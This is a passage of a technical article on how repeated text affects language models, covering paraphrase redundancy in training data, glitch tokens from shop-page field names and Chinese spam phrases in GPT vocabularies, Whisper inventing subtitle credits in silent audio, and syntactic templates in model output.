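Large models may also be affected by repetition that a search for matching text would miss. Kazdan and colleagues, whose group shares many members with Chudnovsky's, studied whether texts with the same meaning affect training the way copies do. They altered 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup by replacing characters, dropping words, capitalizing every other letter, or translating them into Chinese, French or German. For each version they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that text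 would change the model's parameters.

In small models, the gradients of a text and its altered version were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts, because language and capitalization affected the gradients more than meaning did. In more capable models, the gradients of the two versions were consistently more alike than those of unrelated texts. A large model that trains on a privacy policy in four languages may therefore learn much the same thing from each version.

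To estimate how this affects training, Kazdan and colleagues derived a formula for the number of documents that contribute independent information:

```
effective documents = n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1) / K)
```

Here *n* is the number of documents, *K* is the number of distinct meanings among them, and *ρ* is how similar the gradients are for texts that share a meaning. For a million documents with 100,000 distinct meanings, a *ρ* of 0.1 gives 500,000 effective documents and a *ρ* of 1 gives 91,000. By this reasoning, the same dataset is effectively smaller for a more capable model.

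The researchers also searched all 192 million documents for texts with similar meanings, using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour. In samples of up to about a million, similarity rose with sample size along a predictable curve. Above ten million it rose much faster, so small samples underestimate how much of a large collection is redundant. In a collection of 44 million machine-written documents, similarity departed from the curve in samples about a tenth as large. The closest pairs may include both templated pages that deduplication missed and independent articles on the same subject, and researchers cannot tell these apart from similarity scores alone.

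Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from limited pools, the smallest of which held 100,000. Small models did about as well as expected, but the shortfall grew quickly with model size. A developer who tests a dataset only on small models could therefore miss the problem.

These training runs used exact repeats because the researchers could not afford to train models large enough to recognize texts with the same meaning. The larger models also trained on more text, so they went through the pool more often. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, the smallest model would train on each document in the smallest pool about 7 times and the largest about 70 times. That difference could explain the rising penalty even if meaning had no effect. The evidence that large models respond to paraphrases as they do to copies therefore comes from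 the gradients, and the size of the damage has only been estimated.

### What follows for boilerplate

The two 2026 studies by Chudnovsky's and Kazdan's groups repeated whole educational web documents. Hernandez and colleagues repeated a random sample of filtered web pages and books, and listed repeated sentences and paragraphs as a subject for future work.

The share of duplicated tokens is not enough to predict how much capability a model loses, and this should hold for any kind of text. Among the runs with 10% repeats, the loss varied severalfold depending on the repeat count. The share also matters. In the experiments of Hernandez and colleagues, the most damaging repeats cut effective model size by at most 15% when they made up 3% of the tokens, and by about half when they made up 10%.

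Whole pages with a few hundred copies are the closest match to what Hernandez and colleagues tested. The most common boilerplate is much shorter and has far more copies. A thousand different 30-token cookie notices total 30,000 unique tokens, less than 1% of the 4.4 million that harmed the 344-million-parameter model most. By the researchers' reasoning, memorizing so little text should take hardly any capacity, however often it recurs.

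The results at the highest repeat counts fit this. Across the 25 combinations that Chudnovsky and colleagues tested, the median peak loss was 3.1% above the loss without repeats and 1.8% above the loss at the highest repeat count. The most heavily repeated data therefore raised the loss by somewhat over 1%. On their fitted curve, losing 10% of the compute would raise it by 0.7% for the largest model and 1.7% for the smallest. At this extreme, repeated data seems to raise the loss about as much as tokens from which the model learns nothing, though this is a rough comparison of medians.

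The way training works is another reason to expect repeated text to do little harm to capability. For each token, training raises the model's score for the correct token in proportion to 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability the model already gave it. In the invented example of the kettle page, the model gave "cookies" a probability of 0.98 and "sticks" a probability of 0.01, so the correction for "sticks" is about fifty times as large. A notice that the model predicts almost perfectly therefore barely changes the model and mainly wastes compute.

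Repeated text can do harm even when the model's loss on it is low. Hernandez and colleagues found the most damage just as the loss on the repeated text approached zero, because by then the model had used capacity to memorize it. A model may also have to keep relearning boilerplate if other training data overwrites it, as Eichin and colleagues concluded for recited text in Pythia. Very common boilerplate probably still does little harm beyond wasting tokens, but this is an inference from other kinds of text.

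The effect of boilerplate with tens or hundreds of copies, such as the plumber's advertisement and the florist's text in C4, is harder to judge. Each text is short, but a web dataset contains so many that together they could amount to millions of tokens, repeated about as often as the text that did the most damage in the experiments. Chai and Xiong's results give some reason for concern, because repetition did more harm when the text was predictable. After 16 passes, the loss of a model trained on program code was well above its lowest point, while the loss of one trained on books was still at its lowest. However, Chai and Xiong tested each model on new text of the kind it was trained on, so the result does not show that repeated code makes a model worse at prose.

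The most direct evidence on real web text still comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that a model trained without C4's repeated passages predicted new text about as well as one trained with them, or better. This suggests that the copies in C4 did little harm, although most of them fell outside the range that later studies found most harmful. Effects on benchmark scores are less consistent, and Muennighoff and colleagues found no benefit from deduplicating C4 further.

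Training settings also affect how much repetition harms capability. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, to ten times its usual strength reduced this harm by about 70%. Chudnovsky and colleagues used a tenth of the usual strength, and Chai and Xiong used none, so both studies may overstate the harm to models trained with more weight decay.

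## Shop-listing field names in GPT-2's vocabulary

Repeated text can affect a language model even before training begins, when developers decide which strings will be single tokens. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Most are words or common pieces of words, but one is "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", a field name from the code of an online shop's product pages. Such field names are real boilerplate, unlike the documents in most of the training experiments. They became tokens because of repetition, but the tokens were too rare in the models' training text, which is why GPT models behaved oddly when asked to repeat them.

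### Building a vocabulary by merging

GPT-2's vocabulary comes from byte-pair encoding, originally a data compression algorithm. It starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, and repeats the merging step until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the software at a shop called Pike & Daughter writes the field name "inStk", for "in stock", into every product page. A small collection of text contains "inStk" 50 times, the word "in" 40 times and the abbreviation "St" 30 times.

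| Merge | Pair joined | Times the pair occurs | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + n | 90 | in |
| 2 | S + t | 80 | St |
| 3 | in + St | 50 | inSt |
| 4 | inSt + k | 50 | inStk |

The field name "inStk" becomes a single token after four merges. The fragment "inSt" also stays in the vocabulary, although it occurs only inside "inStk". When the tokenizer later processes a product page, it applies the same merges in the same order and always produces "inStk", so the model never trains on "inSt".

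GPT-2's tokenizer splits text at spaces before merging bytes into tokens. A field name can become a single token because programmers write it without spaces, while a cookie notice cannot, however many pages it appears on.

### The dress shop

*SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) brought the odd tokens to wide attention in early 2023 by describing strings that GPT models seemed unable to repeat. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is the username of a Reddit user who posted in a forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. Other strings came from computer game log files, and a large group looked like internal field names from a shopping site.

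Many of that group, including "isSpecialOrderable", "quickShipAvailable", "inventoryQuantity" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", occur together in the source code of a page selling an ivory or champagne-coloured dress. A reader's comment on the post names David's Bridal, an American chain of wedding-dress shops, as the source, which is plausible but hard to confirm because OpenAI did not release the text it used. Shoppers don't normally see these names, so text extraction had presumably left some program code in place.

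GPT-2's tokens are numbered in merge order, so the numbers give some idea of how often each string occurred. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins) lists several of these numbers, and the others are in GPT-2's public vocabulary file.

| Token | Number |
|---|---|
| quickShip | 39,752 |
| isSpecialOrderable | 39,755 |
| inventoryQuantity | 39,756 |
| oreAnd | 40,219 |
| oreAndOnline | 40,240 |
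| InstoreAndOnline | 40,241 |
| BuyableInstoreAndOnline | 40,242 |

The last three numbers are consecutive. Once the algorithm had created "oreAndOnline", the most frequent pair was "Inst" followed by "oreAndOnline", and the next was "Buyable" followed by "InstoreAndOnline". If "oreAndOnline" had often occurred without "Inst" in front of it, the first pair would have been less frequent and its merge would have come later. Frequency falls very roughly in inverse proportion to token number, so a pair that was 1% rarer would have come about 400 places later. The shorter strings therefore hardly ever occurred outside "BuyableInstoreAndOnline".

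The numbers near 39,755 form a similar cluster, as one would expect if every product page contained each of these names equally often.

### Asking for a repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins asked an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary it shares with GPT-2. After checking the failures with ChatGPT, they had 374 problem tokens. They classed 133 as "truly weird" and the other 241 as merely confusing, including pieces of words such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

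GPT-3's answers for "InstoreAndOnline" included "Institute" and "Instruction". For "oreAndOnline", it once spelled out "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" and another time answered "You are a newcommer." A few tokens from other sources produced insults. ChatGPT repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

GPT-2 had no training in following instructions, so the researchers gave it three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a new string to copy. They also tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI that uses GPT-2's vocabulary. The table shows how often each model succeeded on 85 odd tokens, 100 English words and 100 random strings of letters and digits.

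| Model | Odd tokens | English words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models copied random strings well because the tokenizer cuts such strings into short, familiar tokens. An unfamiliar string causes trouble when the whole string is one token that the model has hardly trained on.

### Tokens with almost no training

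A language model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. The vectors start out random, and training adjusts them until tokens with similar uses have similar vectors. If a token never occurs in the training text, its input vector stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero, depending on the training settings. When a user later types that token, the model receives a vector containing almost no information about how the token is used.

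Rumbelow and Watkins measured how far each token's vector was from the average of all the vectors. In GPT-J, the typical distance was 1.00, but "oreAndOnline" and "SolidGoldMagikarp" were both at 0.06.

They suggested that OpenAI built the vocabulary from raw web pages but trained the models on more carefully selected text, so a string could be common in the first collection and nearly absent from the second. This explanation fits GPT-J, whose developers reused OpenAI's vocabulary with different training data.

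The measurements for GPT-2 itself suggest that it probably did train on some of the shop's pages, but that the tokenizer always produced the complete field names and left the fragments unused. In GPT-2 small, the typical distance was 3.39. The fragment "quickShip" was at 1.53, alongside control characters that ordinary text almost never contains. The complete names "isSpecialOrderable" and "inventoryQuantity" were among the farthest, at 5.00 and 5.23.

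The odd answers are therefore weak evidence of how training on repeated text affects a model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) contrasts these "glitch tokens", which are too rare in training, with groups of objectionable words that left a strong trace in the output weights of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. It infers from this trace that the words were unusually common in the model's training data.

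### Finding under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo (2024) showed in *Fishing for Magikarp* that the problem was widespread. They searched systematically for tokens whose vectors resembled those of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later.

Their method depends on how a model stores its vectors. Some models have one set for reading tokens and another for predicting them. For these, Land and Bartolo looked for very short input vectors. Other models, including GPT-2, use a single set for both purposes. In these models, even the vector of a token that never occurs changes, because training lowers its score at every position. All such tokens move in much the same direction, so the researchers measured

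```
distance = 1 − (v · u) / (|v| × |u|)
```

where *v* is the token's vector and *u* is the average vector of the known unused tokens. A distance near zero means that the two point the same way.

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary by prompting the model to repeat each token. A token counted as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. They checked the method on OLMo, a model with public training data, and found that the vector measurements correlated closely with how often each token occurred in that data. They also tested OLMo's other tokens and found that the 2% shortlist had included more than 90% of the failures.

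Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary. The counts were higher when developers borrowed a vocabulary and trained on different data.

| Model | Source of vocabulary | Under-trained tokens / tokens tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 / 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own | 10 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 / 993 |

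"InstoreAndOnline" was one of the tokens that failed in GPT-2. "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, which supports the idea that a mismatch between the two collections caused the failures in the later models.

A string can enter a vocabulary even if only one document repeats it. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a family of code models, to one document that repeats a run-together version of the "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text.

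### Spam phrases in newer vocabularies

Newer vocabularies lack many of the old glitch tokens but contain new ones. OpenAI adopted a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o in May 2024, and Chinese speakers soon noticed phrases from spam sites in it. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes a report in *MIT Technology Review* that blamed polluted tokenizer data. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a whole advertising phrase can become one token, much as a field name can.

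For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a panel of experts label the vocabulary's long Chinese tokens (more than two characters). The panel marked 773 as polluted, including 459 from online gambling and 219 from pornography. In the paper's table, these two groups make up 41% of long Chinese tokens, but the abstract gives "more than 23%". The older GPT-4 vocabulary had no polluted tokens, DeepSeek-V3's had 17, and the Qwen2 to Qwen3 models' had 48.

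GPT-4o correctly repeated 96% of ordinary Chinese tokens but only 54% of the polluted ones. GPT-4.1 repeated 97% and 52%, respectively. GPT-4 Turbo, which uses the older vocabulary, repeated every token of both kinds.

The newer models often answered one spam phrase with another. Zhang and colleagues infer that the phrases were common in the main training data but missing from the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They give the example of a Chinese news page in the public dataset mC4 with spam above and below an ordinary article. One gambling phrase occurred 67 times in the spam. A single page from a dataset that OpenAI may not have used is weak evidence, but it shows how spam can enter training data as boilerplate around normal text.

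OpenAI kept this vocabulary for its next models. Its documentation for *gpt-oss*, a pair of models with downloadable weights released in August 2025, describes a slightly extended version with 201,088 tokens. Zhang and colleagues found the same Chinese tokens in GPT-5.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* argues that GPT-5 trained on phrases from adult websites, because it could translate some of these tokens. It got others wrong every time, which suggests that it had hardly trained on them. The phrases it knew tended to be more common on the code-sharing site GitHub, where they appear in lists of words to block, so GPT-5 may have learned them there rather than from adult sites.

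Other companies' models have glitch tokens as well. Willison (2025) points to tests in which DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models mistook the token " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., October 2026) cites reports of such tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Repairs

OpenAI apparently corrected ChatGPT's handling of the original tokens on 14 February 2023, within weeks of their discovery, though GPT-3 still gave strange answers. A more general remedy is to keep such strings out of the vocabulary. Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, did this for program code by counting how many repositories (separate software projects) contain each pair of tokens. In one version, the algorithm ranks pairs by

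```
priority = number of occurrences × log(number of repositories)
```

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a pair from a single repository gets no priority, no matter how often it occurs there. Another version skips pairs found in too few repositories. With a minimum of 20 repositories, a vocabulary for Java had 20,741 tokens that occurred in newer code, compared with 19,585 for ordinary byte-pair encoding. Small models trained with the modified vocabularies also had far fewer under-trained tokens.

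The same rule could work for web pages if it counted websites instead of repositories. A field name from one dress shop would then get no priority, even if the shop had a million pages. A cookie notice or menu label used by thousands of sites would still rank highly.

The rule also helps avoid fragments, since many of them are steps towards a long string from a single source. Fragments of ordinary words are harder to avoid. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "includ", which is left over in the Qwen vocabularies from building "include" and "including", and proposes removing such tokens after the vocabulary is complete.

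Removing a merge from a trained model's tokenizer can do more harm than good. Tang and colleagues asked two models to repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one task on 17.2% of its tokens and Qwen3.8-27B on 11.9%. These rates are much higher than Land and Bartolo's because the tests are broader, and a model can fail to count the letters of a token it has trained on many times.

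Deleting the merges that create the failing tokens fixed 37% of those tokens in Llama and 41% in Qwen, but it broke so many normal tokens that the overall failure rate rose to 18.9% in Llama and 12.7% in Qwen. For example, the tokenizer needs the fragment "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure". Without that fragment, it splits the word into three pieces, and Qwen failed the tests on "Infrastructure".

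Tang and colleagues instead leave the vocabulary unchanged and replace a glitch token just before the text enters the model. They search in advance for shorter tokens that spell the same string and that the model handles well. When a model received "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as one token, it described a game about building forts. Splitting the token restored the right answer. Across ten models, the method fixed 85% of the failing tokens and broke no normal ones. The best split differs between models, so developers have to repeat the search for each new one.

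## Subtitle credits in Whisper's transcripts of silence

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, often produces text for recordings in which nobody speaks. Much of this text is boilerplate from online video, such as "Thanks for watching", a request to subscribe, or a credit for the subtitles. Like the licences that Pythia models recite, these phrases are common in web data, but Whisper produces them without being given the opening words.

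Whisper's encoder turns up to 30 seconds of audio into lists of numbers, and its decoder writes the transcript one token at a time. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model" because it predicts each token from the preceding text as well as the audio. They trained the original models on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the web, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English.

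### Credits over closing music

Subtitles often end with a line crediting the translator or broadcaster, which stays on screen while the closing music plays or the sound fades out. In training, the model would receive this audio with the credit as its correct transcript. After enough examples, it would learn to write a credit when the audio contains no speech. The blog post *The Sound of Silence* quotes an online discussion in which Whisper users proposed this explanation.

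Whisper also has a special token for segments without speech, and Radford and colleagues included such segments in training. But a silent closing segment with a subtitle credit has text attached, so it presumably counted as speech. The model would then have learned to output the no-speech token for some silences and a credit for others.

Radford and colleagues removed near-duplicate transcripts, but if they compared whole transcripts, credits shared by otherwise different films would have stayed in the data.

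The table shows text that Whisper produced even though nobody said it in the recording. The first three examples come from the users' discussion and the other two from Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026).

| Language | Invented text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | ترجمة نانسي قنقر | Translation by Nancy Qunqar |
| German | Untertitelung des ZDF für funk, 2017 | Subtitling by ZDF for funk, 2017 |
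| Romanian | nu uitati sa da-ti like si subscribe | Don't forget to like and subscribe |
| Russian | Prodolzhenie sleduet | To be continued |
| Malay | terima kasih kerana menonton | Thank you for watching |

ZDF is a German public broadcaster, and funk is an online service for young people. A similar credit appears at the end of some of funk's 2017 videos.

Speech can also trigger this kind of boilerplate. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* describes a 2011 Ethiopian television news broadcast in Amharic. For almost 20 minutes of it, the first large version of Whisper wrote little except "I hope you enjoyed this video" and requests to subscribe. A later version, large-v3, wrote similar lines. Whisper is very poor at recognizing Amharic speech, which is probably why it fell back on these phrases.

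Several of large-v3's lines start exactly 30 seconds apart, the length of audio Whisper processes at a time. The model seems to have generated another sign-off in each segment. Whisper's usual procedure for long recordings may encourage this, because it can give the decoder the previous segment's text as context.

### Tests on recordings without speech

Barański and colleagues (2025) ran large-v3 on a large set of recordings that contained sounds but no speech, so any text it produced was an error. With the language set to English and greedy decoding, the model produced text for 40.3% of the recordings. According to the summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026), the output often consisted of thanks, subtitle-style phrases, filler words, applause markers and imitations of animal sounds.

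A few phrases made up much of this output, and "thanks for watching" alone accounted for 10.32%. Barański and colleagues also found looping, in which the model keeps repeating the same words, and removed the repeats before counting phrases.

The share of recordings that produce text depends heavily on the software around the model. Zolkepli tested large-v3 with fewer safeguards, and it output words for 26 of 42 recordings of quiet room noise (61.9%), 97.0% of 600 music recordings and 89.9% of 1,168 recordings of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as text, all three figures are 100%.

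OpenAI's software discards the text if the no-speech token has a high enough probability and the transcribed words have a low enough one. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested the first condition alone. On three sets of recordings without speech, text from large-v3 remained in 47% of cases when the software discarded anything with a no-speech probability above 0.6, and in 72% when the threshold was 0.9. Zolkepli points out that some systems for running Whisper commercially lack this check.

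OpenAI's software also checks for loops. It compresses each piece of output, and if the text shrinks to less than about two fifths of its original size, which suggests repetition, it decodes the audio again with more randomness.

### Invented text after real speech

The often-quoted figure that Whisper invents text in about 1% of transcripts comes from a different study, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). *Careless Whisper* tested the model on 13,140 short segments of English interviews, in which people with and without aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) told stories and described pictures. In spring 2023, Whisper invented text in 187 segments (1.4%). This rate is much lower than 40.3% because these recordings contained speech, so the two figures measure different failures.

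Most of the invented text in the interviews was not boilerplate. Koenecke and colleagues put only 8% of 312 invented passages in a category that covers video-style language, references to websites and messages thanking viewers. In one passage, a speaker retelling *Cinderella* stopped at "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" Another transcript switched to Chinese and ended with the Chinese for "thanks for watching", although the researchers had set the language to English.

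The study probably undercounted such phrases. To find invented text, the researchers transcribed every segment twice and looked for passages that differed. This method would not have flagged a stock phrase that came out the same both times.

The results support a link with silence. Speech was absent or very faint for 41% of the recording time of people with aphasia, compared with 15% for people without it. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the others. In a statistical model that also included age, speaking speed and other characteristics, each additional second without speech raised the odds of invented text by about 7%.

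When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still had invented text. They credit an update from the previous month that made Whisper skip silent periods.

### Filters, voice detectors and projection

The simplest remedy is to delete known phrases from finished transcripts. Barański and colleagues built a filter from the phrases they had collected, and it lowered the word error rate on speech mixed with other sounds. The word error rate is the number of missing, added and wrong words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. According to Zolkepli, the group's full tally has 30,407 phrases and its selected list has 294. But a filter can also delete "thank you" when somebody really says it.

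Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead edit the decoder's internal state while it is running. To find out what to edit, they used 1,200 recordings of environmental sounds. They paired recordings that had made Whisper invent text with recordings that it had correctly left blank, and subtracted the decoder's state for one from its state for the other. In the large model, a state is a list of 1,280 numbers. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds the directions that account for most of the differences. For one such direction *b*, a vector of length 1, the edit is

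```
new state = h − α × (h · b) × b
```

where *h* is the original state, *h · b* measures how far it points along *b*, and *α* sets the strength of the edit. If a state had only two numbers, (3, 4), and *b* were (0, 1), an edit with *α* = 1 would produce (3, 0). For large-v3, the researchers removed four directions at one of the later decoder layers.

The edit raises the probability of the no-speech token on recordings without speech, so the software discards more of the invented text. The edit does not target any particular phrase.

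Applying the edit to every recording makes Whisper reject a lot of real speech. A gated version therefore transcribes each recording normally first and repeats the transcription with the edit only if the no-speech probability is at least 5%. The table compares the methods on large-v3. The first column of figures is an average over three sets of recordings without speech, and the other two columns are for clearly read audiobooks.

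| Method | Recordings without speech that produced text | Word error rate on speech | Speech recordings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Phrase filter | 44.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Separate voice detector | 5.2% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Gated edit | 4.1% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| Edit on every recording | 0.9% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

The gated edit removes most of the invented text but adds about two errors per hundred words of real speech. The voice detector, a separate program that removes audio without speech before Whisper processes it, removes nearly as much invented text and rejects none of the audiobook recordings, so it looks like the better choice wherever developers can add one. The phrase filter did badly partly because Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used their own list of only 11 phrases, so the result is weak evidence of how a longer list would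 perform.

The average for the original model is also somewhat uncertain. For one of the three sets, the paper gives the same rate, 21.35%, for both the smallest and the largest model tested, which may be a copying error.

Another approach is to train the model on noise with empty transcripts. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) does this while changing only three attention heads in each decoder layer. Zolkepli warns that training on noise alone can teach a model to output nothing even when there is speech. One Malay version of Whisper whose training included recordings without speech wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise recordings. But it correctly transcribed only 41.1% of the phrases in a test where a synthetic voice spoke the kinds of phrases Whisper tends to invent, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

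Zolkepli therefore trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included 22,845 recordings of synthetic voices speaking such phrases. The model trained with these recordings invented words less often on real audio without speech in 31 pairs, and transcribed the spoken phrases better in 32. The best model wrote words for one of the 42 room-noise recordings and transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases. However, the test used the same kind of synthetic speech as the training, which probably inflated the result. The model also made more errors than the original on ordinary speech in other languages.

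The experiment suggests that a model benefits from examples showing when a boilerplate phrase belongs in a transcript and when it does not. Deleting every "thank you for watching" from the training data would remove the correct examples along with the misleading ones.

### How strong the link to subtitles is

OpenAI has not released Whisper's training data, so outsiders cannot check how often the credits occur in it or what audio accompanied them. *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (2023) notes that the rest of the process, from data collection to training, is not public either. The main evidence for a link to subtitles is therefore the invented phrases themselves.

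Some of these phrases are good evidence that the training data contained subtitle credits. A model is very unlikely to produce a particular translator's name, or the combination of ZDF, funk and 2017, by chance. "Thank you" is much weaker evidence because people often say it.

Later versions of Whisper may have learned some credits from earlier ones. According to the *Whisper* model card, OpenAI trained large-v3 on 1 million hours of audio with transcripts from the web and 4 million hours transcribed by the previous version, large-v2. If large-v2 wrote credits over silence in those 4 million hours, they became training text for large-v3 unless OpenAI removed them, and the card lists no such step. In Zolkepli's tests on room noise, large-v3 still invented words less often than large-v2, so any such effect did not make the problem worse overall.

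Whether Whisper writes credits because they accompanied silence in training is less certain. OpenAI's model card gives a more general hypothesis, that the model combines transcribing the audio with predicting the next word from its knowledge of language. On this view, when the audio is uninformative, the decoder writes common text, whether or not that text usually accompanies silence.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Whisper also often invents "so" and "you", which have no obvious connection with the end of a video. The Ethiopian broadcast fits the general hypothesis too, since it presumably contained plenty of speech. But one translator's credit must be rare among all the Arabic sentences in the training data, so its regular appearance in transcripts of silence is hard to explain unless the model had learned to associate it with silence.

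Radford and colleagues did confirm a similar cause for another kind of invented text. Early Whisper models guessed the names of speakers and were almost always wrong. The developers attributed this to the many web transcripts that include the speaker's name, which a model can rarely infer from 30 seconds of audio. Briefly training the models further on transcripts without speaker names stopped the behaviour.

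They do not describe a similar test for credits, but other researchers could run one on open data. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of speech recognition models with public training data and code. To test the explanation directly, researchers could train one model on the original subtitles and another on the same subtitles without their closing credits, then give both models silent recordings.

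## Repeated sentence patterns and learning from examples in a prompt

Whisper's subtitle credits recur in almost exactly the same words. Other text repeats only in form, as when two advertisements offer different flights or two film reviews use the same kinds of phrases. Language models learn these forms too, and sometimes fill them with the wrong details. But similar phrases within one stretch of training text also seem to help models develop the ability to learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Most experiments on this effect used ordinary text, not boilerplate.

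### Sentences as word classes

To find repeated forms, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, replaced each word with its word class. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have only the word "a" in common, but both become

```
determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun
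```

A syntactic template is a sequence of word classes that recurs in a collection of texts. Unlike the form behind a templated page, it has no fixed words. The researchers looked at sequences of four to eight word classes and kept the 100 most frequent in each collection.

When models summarized film reviews, an average of 95% of their summaries contained a template six words long, compared with 46% of summaries written by people. Part of this difference comes from length, since OLMo-7B's summaries averaged 194 words and the human ones 25. OLMo-7B produced 0.041 templates per word, almost the same as people (0.040), but Llama 3 70B produced 0.151.

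Shaib and colleagues then looked for OLMo-7B's templates in its public training data, Dolma. They tagged a sample of 10 billion tokens and listed the 50,000 most common sequences of six word classes. The list included 75% of the model's templates but only 34% of other sequences chosen at random. (The paper's abstract gives 76% and 35%, and describes the second figure as a share of human-written text.)

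This is weaker evidence of learning from the training data than it seems, because templates are frequent by definition, and a sequence that is frequent in one collection of English is likely to be frequent in another. A comparison with templates from human summaries would be more informative. The evidence of when the model learned the templates is clearer. At the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens of training, its perplexity was about 200 on text that matched templates and about 500 on other text of the same length. It had therefore learned the templates long before it was trained to follow instructions.

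### Style memorization

Shaib and colleagues used the same part-of-speech tags for a looser test of memorization. They took the most common 100-word strings in the Dolma sample and prompted OLMo-7B with 50 tokens from each. They counted a string as style-memorized if the continuation had the same parts of speech in the same order as the original text. The model style-memorized 6.4% of the strings, including the 5.3% it reproduced exactly, so the looser test found about a fifth more memorized strings.

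One of the extra cases is a property listing. The training text gives the average asking rent for industrial space in a place called Peterson as $5.94 per square foot per year, and the rate for Class B buildings as $5.63. OLMo-7B reproduced these sentences but gave both rents as $13.92 and changed "Class B" to "Class A". An exact-match test would miss this case, and so would the reconstruction class used for Pythia, which covers only exact repeats and counting sequences.

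The researchers treat the new figures as substitutions by the model, but OLMo-7B may instead have been reproducing another page word for word, because property sites often publish the same listing with different figures. The same doubt applies to another of their examples, in which the training text contains the odd phrase "quartiers of irritation" and the model wrote "quarters of annoyance". Both phrases look like the output of programs that swap synonyms to disguise copied articles, so Dolma may contain several versions of the same article. Searching the training data for the altered wording would help settle this.

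In either case, a model that has read many copies of a listing may produce a convincing one with the wrong price.

### Patterns tied to a subject

A model may also learn to associate a sentence pattern with a particular subject. To test this, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples based on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own sentence pattern. The wording was deliberately vague so that it would not reveal the subject. One version for countries was "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]".

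The researchers then asked the models to complete sentences about the same facts, using either the usual pattern or one that belonged to another kind of fact. They also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same class, or rephrased the whole sentence. The table shows the share of correct answers from the instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters.

| Change to the wording | Usual pattern | Pattern from another kind of fact |
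|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 51% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 43% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 49% |
| Random words | 22% | 27% |
| Rephrased sentence | 75% | 63% |

Some of the errors show what the model had learned. With the pattern for saying what kind of thing something is, it completed a sentence about Catalonia with "province" instead of "Spain". For Tarn-et-Garonne, a French department named after two rivers, it wrote "river" instead of "France".

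These answers are more reasonable than they look, because the wording was so vague that the pattern was the main clue to which fact the researchers wanted. "Province", for example, is a reasonable answer to what Catalonia is. The experiment shows that models learn to use a pattern as a clue when they have little other information. It is weaker evidence that they would follow the pattern when the wording clearly asks for something else.

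In the MIT news article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe reports that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense, for example answering "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France". But in the fine-tuning experiment, no model exceeded 28% accuracy on nonsense sentences. The antonym results fit the claim better, although replacing several words with their opposites can restore the original meaning. For example, one antonym version used "lack a superficial detachment", which is close to having an association.

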